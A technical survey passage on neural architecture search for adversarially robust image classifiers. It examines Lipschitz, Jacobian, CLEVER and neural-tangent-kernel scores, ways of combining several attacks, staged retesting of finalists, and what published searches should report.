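The product runs over all nodes in all cells. At each node, α weights the candidate operations on a connection, β weights the incoming connections, and λₒ is the constant of operation o. This constant is 0 for the zero operation, 1 for a skip or max pooling, 1/√S for average pooling with stride S, and the largest singular value of the weight matrix for a convolution. C covers the classifier and the loss.

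Small differences in the cells' constants compound across a network. Twenty cells with a constant of 1.5 each give a product of about 3,300, while twenty with a constant of 0.9 give about 0.12. A real perturbation would grow 3,300-fold only if each cell amplified, by its full constant, the exact change that the previous cell passed on. Ranking designs by this score assumes that those with lower estimates also amplify real attacks less.

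The estimate can also be too low, because nodes in a cell can act on the same input in parallel. Suppose node A halves the cell's input and node B copies that same input unchanged. Their constants are 0.5 and 1, so the product is 0.5, but B passes on the full perturbation.

Dong and colleagues treat α and β as random variables, which makes the logarithm of the estimate approximately normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The search then tries to keep the estimate below a limit λ* with a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence, the exact condition is

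ln λ* − μ ≥ 1.645σ

Dong and colleagues replace σ with σ² to make the constraint convex. If σ is 0.2, the altered condition requires a margin of 0.066 instead of 0.329, and the actual confidence can be as low as 63%.

The singular values also apply to L2 changes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times the usual L2 budget. The limit on the loss is therefore much weaker for L∞ attacks. Dong and colleagues expect robustness to one kind of attack to carry over to the other.

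### CLEVER

The Jacobian score ignores how far an image is from being misclassified. CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, includes that distance. For an image x of class y, the score is the smallest value, over all wrong classes j, of

(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / Lⱼ

where Lⱼ is the largest gradient norm of f_y − f_j within a chosen radius of x. The score cannot exceed that radius. In the linear example, the gap is 0.2 and the gradient of the gap is (3, −2), with an absolute sum of 5. CLEVER is then 0.2/5 = 0.04, exactly the L∞ change needed to reach the boundary between the classes. Halving both outputs or adding 10x₁ to both leaves it unchanged.

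The largest gradient of a deep network is unknown, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling. It draws batches of random points near the image, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. If the points miss a steep region, the estimate Lⱼ is too small and the score is too high. CLEVER is therefore an estimate of a lower bound on the safe distance, and the true distance may be smaller.

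Avoiding an attack doesn't necessarily save computation here. Fifty batches of 100 points would need 5,000 gradients, or 10,000 passes counting forward and backward separately, for one image and one wrong class. AutoAttack needed about 6,700 passes per image on the large network described earlier.

Gambella and colleagues describe REASON, which combines a genetic search over a supernet with the CLEVER score. They regard CLEVER as general because it doesn't depend on any one attack. Ian Goodfellow had already disputed its reliability in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), arguing that masked gradients distort CLEVER scores as well as the results of attacks. For example, if a network rounds its inputs to a few levels, the gradient at random points will be zero. CLEVER then gives the highest possible score, even though a small change that crosses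 a rounding threshold may alter the class.

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the evaluator has full access to the network and can replace a masking layer's gradient with that of a smooth approximation before computing CLEVER. The original theory also assumes that the function is Lipschitz, which rules out functions with jumps.

The reply works when the masking comes from a known layer that someone added as a defence. A search has thousands of candidates, and in some of them masking may arise from training or from an unexpected combination of ordinary layers. The search program would first have to detect the masking and find its source. Goodfellow's objection is therefore stronger for architecture search than for the evaluation of a single network.

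### The test on 6,466 networks

Jung and colleagues tested the Jacobian and Hessian scores on every design in their standard-trained benchmark. For each network, they computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the largest Hessian eigenvalue on ten batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images, first with random weights and again after training. They then compared the rankings with those from the attacks.

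Both scores correlated well with robustness under FGSM, and under the other attacks when perturbations were small. The correlation broke down at larger perturbations, most clearly under Auto-PGD. Jung and colleagues call the scores a good first approach but advise caution when perturbations are larger.

The breakdown has two plausible causes. Derivatives at the image describe the network less accurately further from it, so the scores should become less accurate as the budget grows. The floor effect at 8/255 could also be responsible, since even a perfect score couldn't predict a ranking that depends mostly on chance. The good correlation with FGSM fits both explanations, because FGSM leaves enough accuracy to rank the networks and also relies on the same gradient as the Jacobian score.

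Clean accuracy may also explain much of that correlation, since architectures in this benchmark rank similarly by clean accuracy and by accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. Computing the two scores for the adversarially trained benchmark would be more informative because it has no floor effect, and Wu and colleagues have released the trained weights.

### Zero-cost proxies

A zero-cost proxy is a score computed from an untrained network in a few passes. Researchers first used these proxies to predict clean accuracy. CRoZe, by Ha, Kim and Hwang, applies them to robustness. It gives an untrained network a higher score when its features, weights and gradients are similar for clean and perturbed images. The assumption is that a network that responds consistently with random weights will also do so after training. CRoZe takes little compute, but it is not entirely free of attacks because it has to generate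 perturbed images for every candidate.

Feng and colleagues wanted a proxy that needs no adversarial images and has a theoretical basis. They start from the neural tangent kernel, which compares two images through the network's gradients with respect to its weights:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

For infinitely wide networks, this kernel stays constant during training, and its smallest eigenvalue λ limits the remaining error after training time t:

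‖y − f_t(x)‖² ≤ e^(−λt) ‖y − f₀(x)‖²

Here f₀ is the untrained network and f_t the trained one. A larger λ means faster learning. Feng and colleagues then put an adversarial image x̂ in place of x:

‖y − f_t(x̂)‖² ≤ e^(−λ̂t) ‖y − f₀(x̂)‖²

where λ̂ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel for adversarial images. The right-hand side limits the adversarial loss after training, but computing it would require an attack. They therefore make two substitutions. The curvature estimate from AdvRush takes the place of the initial adversarial loss, and λ from clean images takes the place of −λ̂. With a minus sign in front, so that higher is better, the proxy becomes

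R = −e^(λt) × curvature

For speed, they use the average of the kernel's entries instead of its smallest eigenvalue, but the two can move in opposite directions. For two images, a kernel with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has an average entry of 1.5 and a smallest eigenvalue of 1. If all four entries are 2, the average rises to 2 but the smallest eigenvalue falls to 0.

Their search covered 1,000 random designs from the DARTS space in 0.017 GPU days, or about 1.5 seconds per design. The CRoZe search took 0.2 GPU days. Their finished network also had slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack than CRoZe's.

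### Replacing an adversarial quantity with a clean one

The weakest step is replacing −λ̂ with λ, which requires the two eigenvalues to move in opposite directions from one design to another. Feng and colleagues justify this by observing that the clean kernel value correlates positively with clean accuracy and negatively with adversarial accuracy. They suggest that the two kinds of accuracy compete.

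Clean accuracy and robustness often don't conflict across architectures. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, designs rank almost the same by clean accuracy as by accuracy under PGD attacks. Adversarial training may reduce a given network's clean accuracy, but that doesn't imply that a design with high clean accuracy is less robust than another design trained in the same way. The correlation could differ in the much larger DARTS space, so the observation may be correct there even if a trade-off between accuracy and robustness doesn't explain it.

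The attempted proof of the relation in the paper's appendix first rearranges the limit on the training error to get a lower bound for λ, but the rearrangement gives an upper bound. If the error falls from 4 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, the original inequality becomes 1 ≤ 4e^(−λ), so λ is at most ln 4, or about 1.39.

The next step would fail even with a correct bound. The appendix writes

λ̂ = −λ + b + ξ

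where b comes from the training errors and ξ is whatever margin makes the equation true. Because ξ can differ between designs, the minus sign doesn't make λ̂ fall when λ rises. With b = 0, one design could have λ = λ̂ = 1 and ξ = 2, and another λ = λ̂ = 2 and ξ = 4. Both satisfy the equation, and the two eigenvalues rise together. The substitution therefore has only empirical support.

Reversing the sign also removes the original reason for including the kernel. In the error limit, a large eigenvalue is good because the network learns quickly, but in the proxy it lowers the score, and no other term measures whether the network can learn. A network that gives the same output for every image would get the highest possible score, zero, because its curvature is zero.

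This may be related to a weakness that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the 100 highest-scoring designs have no skip connections, and such designs can be hard to train because their gradients vanish. Feng and colleagues warn that the proxy may overrate them because it scores the initial weights without accounting for the effect of skips. Weak gradients also make the kernel entries small, which raises the score because its sign is reversed. The design their search chose has two skips in its main cell, so it is not an example of the problem.

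### The test on 223 networks

Feng and colleagues built Tiny-RobustBench to test the proxy on networks whose accuracies remain informative under strong attacks. It contains 223 designs from the DARTS space, each adversarially trained for 105 epochs with seven-step PGD at 8/255. The proxy's ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.33 with adversarial accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the best existing proxy. Without ties, a τ of 0.33 means that the proxy ordered about two thirds of pairs correctly, whereas a random score would order about half correctly.

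MGM, an earlier proxy that uses the kernel average with its original sign, had a τ of −0.29. Reversing its sign would give 0.29, so the kernel average alone accounts for most of the new proxy's τ of 0.33. With 223 networks, the chance error in τ is roughly 0.045, about the same as the difference between these two values. One search with the new proxy produced a network with 52.00% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 49.07% for one search with reversed MGM.

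The paper refers to this dataset when explaining why the sign should change. If the sign was chosen on these 223 networks, they don't provide an independent test of it. A new sample of adversarially trained networks, preferably from another search space, would provide one.

On the standard-trained benchmark, τ was 0.38 for all four attacks at a budget of 0.1/255. At larger budgets, it rose as high as 0.47 under FGSM but vanished under Auto-PGD and Square Attack. Feng and colleagues attribute the lost correlation to near-zero accuracies. Accuracy under a change as small as 0.1/255 should be close to clean accuracy, so the positive correlation at that budget fits poorly with the idea that the proxy detects robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

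The settings also cast doubt on the curvature term. The default h of 50 moves each of an image's 3,072 values by about 0.9. Even if the network first rescales its inputs by a factor of four, that is about seven times the usual attack budget. Feng and colleagues found that τ stayed at 0.33 as they varied h from 0.5 to 5,000, and they present this as evidence of stability. But at h = 5,000 each value moves by about 90, far outside any valid image, so the term probably measures some general property of the gradients rather than the curvature near the image.

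The time t is also only loosely connected to the theory. It is supposed to represent the training epoch, but its default is five million. Feng and colleagues note that in practice it balances the two terms. τ was 0.29 with t at a hundredth of the default and 0.26 with t at a hundred times the default.

### Kernels built from attacked images

Wu and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept adversarial images in the kernel. Their theory gives an upper bound on the error of wide networks under attack. For adversarially trained networks, the bound depends on a kernel built from images that have been attacked, then attacked again in their altered form. The bound is lower when this kernel's smallest eigenvalue is larger.

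On their benchmark, they compared scores from clean kernels with scores from kernels built on images attacked once or twice. Scores from the attacked kernels correlated clearly better with accuracy after adversarial training. Kernels built with FGSM generally did better than those built with PGD, and FGSM also takes less computation. Since the kernel needs only a small number of images (50 in their search), replacing an FGSM kernel with a clean one would save little computation.

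They also ran several existing search methods on the benchmark. KNAS, EigenNAS, NASI and NASWOT score untrained networks. For KNAS, they built the kernel from images perturbed with PGD. For comparison, random search trained and attacked 150 designs and kept the best.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| KNAS | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | 76.6% | 47.1% |
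| NASI | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| AdvRush | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | 33.2% | 21.3% |
| Random search guided by PGD | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| Most robust design | 79.4% | 48.2% |

Three of the four training-free methods matched random search and came within about a point of the most robust design. EigenNAS and NASWOT have the same results on all five reported measures, so they probably chose the same network. NASI failed, which shows that training-free methods do not always produce a usable ranking.

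AdvRush was 15 points below the most robust design, but it did better than DARTS, the search it extends, and the curvature penalty may have helped. The result therefore doesn't show that curvature is a bad score. A fair test would use curvature to score candidates in local search, which needs only a number for each one.

### Does this remove the danger of overfitting?

A search that never runs FGSM cannot favour a design merely because FGSM fails on it, but it can still favour designs that look insensitive for reasons unrelated to robustness. The table shows how three changes to a network would affect four of the scores.

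| Score | Same output for every image | All outputs multiplied by a large number | Inputs rounded to a few levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | Best possible | Worse | Best possible almost everywhere |
| Curvature of the loss | Best possible | Can become best possible | Best possible almost everywhere |
| RACL's Lipschitz estimate | Best possible if zero operations cause it | Unchanged if only the classifier changes | No finite constant for rounding |
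| CLEVER | Highest allowed value for images of the predicted class | Unchanged | Usually the highest allowed value |

Large outputs can improve the curvature score because they can make the gradient of the loss zero at both points, which is the same failure that makes FGSM return an image unchanged. They would worsen a Jacobian norm computed from the raw outputs, so that norm could reveal this form of masking. Masking cannot inflate a valid certified bound, unlike the other scores here, but the bound may be too loose to rank deep networks.

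DSRNA, AdvRush and RACL include classification loss in their objectives, which keeps the search away from networks that give the same output for every input. This doesn't prevent gradient masking, because a network that masks gradients can still be accurate on clean images.

Unlike a successful attack, a high Jacobian norm does not prove that a network is vulnerable on an image, as the example with 10x₁ showed. A search that uses such a score may therefore reject robust designs as well as keep fragile ones.

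The errors matter less if the score is only used to shortlist designs. Under the normal model used earlier, a τ of 0.33 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of sin(π × 0.33/2), or about 0.5. The highest-scoring design out of 1,000 would then be about as robust as the best of ten chosen with a perfect test. That is a good result for about 25 minutes on one GPU, but the estimate fails if one of the weaknesses in the table gives a few designs extreme scores.

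## Scoring with several attacks and retesting the finalists

A search that relies on one attack can overrate networks that this attack fails to break but others would. It can instead score every candidate with several attacks, or score with one fast attack and retest the best candidates with stronger ones. Using several attacks adds computation for every candidate and requires a rule for combining the results. Retesting spends the extra computation on only a few networks, but it cannot recover a robust design that the fast attack ranked too low.

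### Four ways to combine attacks

A search that uses several attacks can score each architecture by its average robust accuracy, its lowest robust accuracy, or its union accuracy, which is the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack. It can also treat robust accuracy under each attack as a separate objective and keep the architectures on the Pareto front.

Union accuracy does not follow from the separate accuracies. Suppose two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correct, so each fools 40. If both fool the same 40, then 60 images survive both attacks. If they fool entirely different images, only 20 survive. For attacks with robust accuracies R₁, R₂ and so on, union accuracy lies between

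max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − Rⱼ)) and min Rⱼ

A search therefore has to record the result for each image as well as the totals. The three networks below are invented.

| Network | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average | Worst single attack | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 70% | 40% | **55%** | 40% | 38% |
| L | 52% | 50% | 51% | **50%** | 30% |
| M | 48% | 47% | 47.5% | 47% | **45%** |

Each rule selects a different network. The Pareto front contains K and L but excludes M, because L is more accurate than M under both attacks. A Pareto front based on accuracy under each attack can therefore discard the network with the highest union accuracy, unless union accuracy is also an objective.

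Union accuracy is the right measure when all the attacks make the same kind of change within the same budget, because each added attack is another attempt to find a counterexample. Adding a useless attack raises the average but leaves union accuracy unchanged. For the network by Mądry and colleagues described earlier, the four parts of AutoAttack give an average accuracy of 46.7%, a lowest single-attack accuracy of 44.28% and a union accuracy of 44.04%.

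The choice is less obvious when the attacks make different kinds of change, such as small pixel changes and rotations. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define both an average error and the error against an attacker who picks the worst kind of change for each image, and consider the second more natural for security. An average fits better if it is weighted by how often each kind of attack occurs and those frequencies are known.

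In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each network's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against the same attack. The best average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30, and different networks achieved them. A search that scored candidates by the worst of so many attacks would run into the floor effect again.

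Union accuracy also takes less computation than average accuracy, because later attacks can skip images on which an earlier attack succeeded, as in AutoAttack. If PGD-20 leaves 60% correct, a second attack of the same length adds an average of 24 passes per test image instead of 40. But union accuracy can overestimate robustness to an attacker who combines different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, even on a linear classifier, combining weaker pixel changes with a smaller rotation or shift can do more harm than either at full strength.

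### ES-CRNA-ME and its twelve measures

In *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) present ES-CRNA-ME, a search method that scores candidates by their average accuracy on clean images and under 11 attacks. Five attacks change an image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast or angle. A sixth chains those five with PGD. The other five change pixel values directly with a nominal budget of 1/255, using FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD that carries momentum from step to step.

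Candidates take their weights from a supernet, so the attacks account for much of the computation. To reduce it, Sun and colleagues measured how the 12 accuracies correlate and merged measures that correlated above about 0.7. Clean accuracy also stood in for saturation and rotation, hue for contrast, and PGD for one of the momentum attacks, which left eight measures. A coefficient makes up for the missing ones:

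k = (sum of the accuracies in the group) / (accuracy on the measure kept)

For hue and contrast, k averaged 2.01, so the search measured accuracy under the hue attack and multiplied it by 2.01.

The second saving came from a surrogate, a small neural network that predicts the combined score from a description of the design. Sun and colleagues first trained it on 200 designs, each scored on only 100 images. With so few images, the chance error in a single accuracy can reach five points. An evolutionary search then ran for 20 generations with a population of 20, using the surrogate to score the offspring. In each generation, the program tested three new designs on 5,000 images and updated the surrogate with the results. Including the starting population, only about 80 designs needed the larger test.

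Merging reduced the search from 2.5 to 1.5 GPU days, and the surrogate reduced it to 0.5. After standard training, the designs from the three versions of the search averaged 71.51%, 71.38% and 71.75% over the 12 measures, so the shortcuts did not noticeably lower the average. The next best network, from the RNAS search, averaged 71.36%.

A surrogate can also rank designs badly without anyone noticing. MSuNAS, a search method described by Gambella and colleagues, keeps four kinds of surrogate and in each iteration uses the one with the highest Kendall's τ.

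### Five networks and a lenient average

The correlations that decided which measures to merge came from only five networks. The reported values, such as 0.74, 0.8 and 0.95, match those that Kendall's τ can take for five networks with at most one tie. Two unrelated measures would reach 0.8 about 4% of the time, since 5 of the 120 possible orders agree that closely. Twelve measures form 66 pairs, so about three pairs would pass the threshold by chance, compared with the seven that Sun and colleagues list.

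The sample of five networks also failed to reveal an obvious duplicate. In their final CIFAR-10 results for 11 networks, accuracies under L∞ PGD and one of the momentum attacks never differ by more than 1.2 points, yet that pair isn't among the seven. Using 50 networks instead of five would reduce the standard error of τ for unrelated measures from about 0.41 to 0.10.

The other weakness is that half of the 12 measures in the average are clean accuracy and accuracy under the five mild changes. Accuracies on these six are high, so they make up 61% of the winner's total on CIFAR-10. The table splits the averages into these six measures and the six stronger attacks.

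| Dataset and network | Clean and mild changes | Stronger attacks | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ES-CRNA-ME | 87.48% | 56.02% | 71.75% |
| CIFAR-10, RNAS | 86.69% | 56.04% | 71.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ES-CRNA-ME | 61.00% | 31.94% | 46.47% |
| CIFAR-100, P-DARTS | 64.50% | 28.10% | 46.30% |

On CIFAR-10, the lead over RNAS comes entirely from clean and mildly changed images. On CIFAR-100, the lead is almost four points under the stronger attacks, which the overall average doesn't show. An average of 71.75% also makes the network seem much more robust than it is. The network classifies only 12.5% of images correctly under the chained attack, so its union accuracy can't be higher than that.

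The lead of 0.39 points on CIFAR-10 is also small compared with the likely chance error. All the accuracies under the five pixel attacks are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that each was measured on 500 images. At 50% accuracy, each figure would then have a standard error of 2.2 points.

### One random attack per candidate

Liu and Jin avoided the computation of several attacks by drawing one of five at random for each candidate. The five were FGSM, seven-step PGD, the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start), a one-step attack from a random start, and a transfer attack using FGSM images made on another network, VGG-19. Accuracies under different attacks aren't directly comparable, so Liu and Jin converted each error rate to

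(error − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the error under the same attack for 18 hand-designed networks. An error of 65% under an attack with μ = 60% and σ = 5% counts the same as 34% under one with μ = 30% and σ = 4%.

Drawing the attack at random adds noise to the comparison, since two candidates are tested with the same attack only one time in five. The algorithm also scores only new offspring and keeps their parents' old scores, so a parent that was tested with the attack it resists best keeps that favorable score for the rest of the search.

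Liu and Jin compared their mixed-attack search with one that used FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, their best network had 42.55% accuracy under FGSM and 39.71% under PGD, compared with 40.72% and 37.90% for the best network from the FGSM search. But the average accuracy of all the networks each search returned differed by only about 0.3 points under either attack. On CIFAR-100, every network from the mixed search beat every network from the FGSM search under both attacks. Because each search was run only once, these results are modest evidence for mixing attacks.

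The basic iterative method, one of the five attacks, apparently failed. The first network in the earlier table from this search has 37.72% accuracy under PGD but 73.79% under the basic iterative method, with the same budget, step size and number of steps. Its accuracy under FGSM, which takes only one step, is 40.24%. The basic iterative method lacks PGD's random start, but that can hardly explain a gap of 36 points, so the settings or the code were probably wrong. About a fifth of the candidates received their robustness score from this attack, and the conversion gave it the same influence as PGD.

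### A range of budgets

A network can resist changes of 8/255 and fail completely at slightly larger ones. Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness*, therefore designed WsrNAS to score designs at several budgets at once. By default it tries to reduce

0.8 × clean loss + 0.2 × Σ βᵢ × (loss at budget εᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ add up to 1. The search uses 6 or 11 budgets but runs a real attack at only three of them. A small network estimates the perturbations for the other budgets from those three. In a test on seven networks, real attacks reduced average accuracy from 73.0% to 38.7%, and the estimated ones reduced it to 43.6%. Another small network predicts the losses from the architecture, which makes the gradient for the search cheap to compute. With 11 budgets, the search took 4.0 GPU days, compared with an estimated 7.4 when it ran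 a real attack at every budget.

Cheng and colleagues tested the finished networks with PGD at four budgets. All the networks below were trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method. NAS-OOD is an architecture from another search.

| Design | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.17 | ε = 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched at 1 budget | 45.8% | 19.1% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 21.7% |
| Searched at 6 budgets | 46.3% | 20.1% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 22.9% |
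| Searched at 11 budgets | 47.5% | 22.1% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| NAS-OOD | 50.3% | 20.6% | 10.5% | 3.8% | 21.3% |

Averaging is more sensible here than across different kinds of attack. If a network classifies an image correctly under every change up to 0.25, it also does so under every smaller change, so union accuracy would equal accuracy at the largest budget. But three of the four budgets are more than three times the usual 8/255 (about 0.03). NAS-OOD has the lowest average even though it is the most robust of the four at the usual budget. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their designs can be one or two points behind the best alternatives at 0.03.

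With a perturbation limit of 0.25, an attacker can change every colour value by up to a quarter of its range. Croce and colleagues say the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark include excessively large perturbations and averaging over attacks instead of reporting the worst case.

The training recipe also had a larger effect than some differences between designs. With seven-step PGD training, one WsrNAS design averaged 24.8% and the RACL design 23.4%. Retraining that WsrNAS design with other settings raised its average to 27.9% but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

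A search could cover several attacks as well as several budgets by using the method in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). The method takes the best result any attack achieved at each budget, which gives one curve per network.

### Cheap attacks first, strong attacks for the finalists

Staged testing avoids running every attack on every candidate. A fast attack scores all of them, a stronger one retests a shortlist, and AutoAttack tests a few finalists after full training. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, similarly rejects running 11 attacks per image because a benchmark needs to be fast enough to test many models. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) used stages while developing a defence. Quick tests ran the first two parts of AutoAttack on 128 images, while detailed tests ran all four on 1,024 images and took several hours.

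The stages could look like this for 1,000 candidates with weights from a supernet. The AutoAttack figure assumes the 6,700 passes per image that Melis and colleagues measured on a large robust network. The finalists get 50 epochs of adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

| Stage | Networks | Images per network | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 million |
| PGD-20 | 50 | 5,000 | 10 million |
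| Adversarial training | 5 | 50,000, for 50 epochs | 200 million |
| AutoAttack | 5 | 10,000 | 335 million |

The total is about 547 million passes, not counting the supernet's training. Running AutoAttack on 1,000 images for each of the 1,000 candidates could take up to 6.7 billion passes and would still test only weights inherited from the supernet. Adversarially training all the candidates would take 40 billion passes.

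The first two stages make up only 2% of the total, so a longer shortlist adds little. Doubling the shortlist to 100 networks would add 10 million passes, whereas each extra finalist adds 107 million.

### How long the shortlist should be

The right shortlist length depends on how well the low-compute score ranks the candidates. The table uses the normal model from earlier, with 1,000 candidates and a standard deviation of two points in true robustness. The middle column gives the shortlist length needed for a 90% chance of including the most robust candidate. The last column gives the expected robustness of the best network on a shortlist of ten, in points above the average candidate.

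| Correlation ρ | Length for a 90% chance | Best of a shortlist of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 310 | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | about 100 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | about 40 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | about 13 | 6.4 |
| 0.95 | about 6 | 6.5 |

At ρ = 0.5, a search must retest almost a third of its candidates to find the single best design. But retesting a shortlist of only ten raises the expected result from 3.2 points without retesting to 5.4, out of a possible 6.5. These figures assume that the retest identifies the best network on the shortlist.

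A few candidates with masked gradients would make this calculation unreliable. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 candidates defeat the attack and take the top ten places, so a shortlist would need 11 places to include the most robust of the other 990. Since retests take little compute, it makes sense to choose a longer shortlist than the table suggests. This is especially important in evolutionary searches, where the top candidates are often close relatives with the same flaw.

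To estimate ρ, a researcher has to retest a random sample of candidates, because the shortlist covers only a narrow range of scores. Running PGD-20 on 50 random candidates with 1,000 images each takes 2 million passes, but this measures only the error from the attack. To measure the error from inherited weights as well, the researcher has to fully train the sampled networks. Training 20 of them would take 800 million passes, more than the whole staged search.

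### What a published search should report

Testing the winner with an attack that the search never used shows whether it is robust or merely resists the attacks used in the search. The new attack should work differently from the old ones, so after a search that used FGSM, an attack without gradients is a better check than PGD. A held-out attack can also change which architectures look best. Dai and colleagues trained ResNets of four sizes and found that the two smaller ones generally did better over their full range of attacks. They suggest that the larger ones overfit to the types of attack used in training.

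An attack stops being held out once someone uses it to choose a winner. If five finalists are equally robust and each AutoAttack result has a random error of half a point, the highest result is on average 0.6 points too high. Many published leads are no larger than this bias.

When a search scores thousands of candidates on the same images, some can rank high by luck. Retesting on fresh images can detect this, though not gradient masking. For CIFAR-10, researchers can use CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on networks from their leaderboard using such alternative sets and found a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on those sets and on CIFAR-10. A design that drops far down the ranking on new images would therefore be unusual.

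Training a design several times with different random seeds separates its quality from the luck of one run. Le and Cao (2026) give an extreme example in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks that differed only in their seeds to recognise handwritten digits, then used a verifier to prove robustness on 100 images each. Across the networks, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for clean accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of images with proven robustness. The second figure doesn't apply to PGD accuracy, because Le and Cao measured proofs rather than attacks and chose budgets at which the proven share was neither near 0% nor near 100%.

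Picking the best-scoring seed doesn't reliably help either. Le and Cao compared each network's results on two halves of the images. The correlation between the two halves was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars.

The variation is much smaller for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. In tests by Valentim and colleagues, PGD-20 accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between runs. With that much variation, two designs need about four runs each before a one-point difference between their averages equals two standard errors.

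A random-search baseline shows how much the search procedure contributes beyond the search space and training recipe. It should draw designs at random, score them with the same attacks and total computation, and put the best ones through the same retests. The "Random" entry in the results by Sun and colleagues isn't such a baseline, because it is a single random design. The published average for that design on CIFAR-10 is 51.08%, but its 12 accuracies average 57.94%. Using the second figure reduces ES-CRNA-ME's lead from 20.7 points to 13.8. A proper random search would probably narrow the lead further.

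Finally, a paper should report how well the fast score and the strong attack agree among the top candidates, because a fast score can separate good designs from bad ones without ranking the good ones correctly. The paper can report the overlap between the two top-ten lists or the accuracy lost by relying on the fast score. The retests on the shortlist already supply most of the data.

### Overfitting a fixed set of attacks

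Using several attacks makes it harder for a search to exploit the attacks' weaknesses, but doesn't prevent it. Under union accuracy, a fragile design scores well only if every attack in the set fails on it, but attacks that all follow gradients often fail together. Four of Liu and Jin's five attacks use the candidate's own gradients, so a network without useful gradients could resist all four.

Tramèr and Boneh observed this kind of failure in training. They trained a digit classifier against gradient attacks under three measures of distance. The classifier learned to resist L∞ attacks and appeared to resist the other two kinds, but its gradients were misleading. Its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that use no gradients. An architecture search that keeps the highest-scoring designs under the same three attacks would favour any design that makes such misleading gradients more likely.

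Adding an attack that doesn't use gradients to the score would remove this advantage, but the search could then favour designs on which the new attack also fails. Croce and colleagues encourage outside researchers to attack the networks on their leaderboard with methods tailored to each one, partly to keep new defences from adapting to AutoAttack. Tailoring an attack takes human effort, so it is practical for the winner of a search but not for 1,000 candidates.
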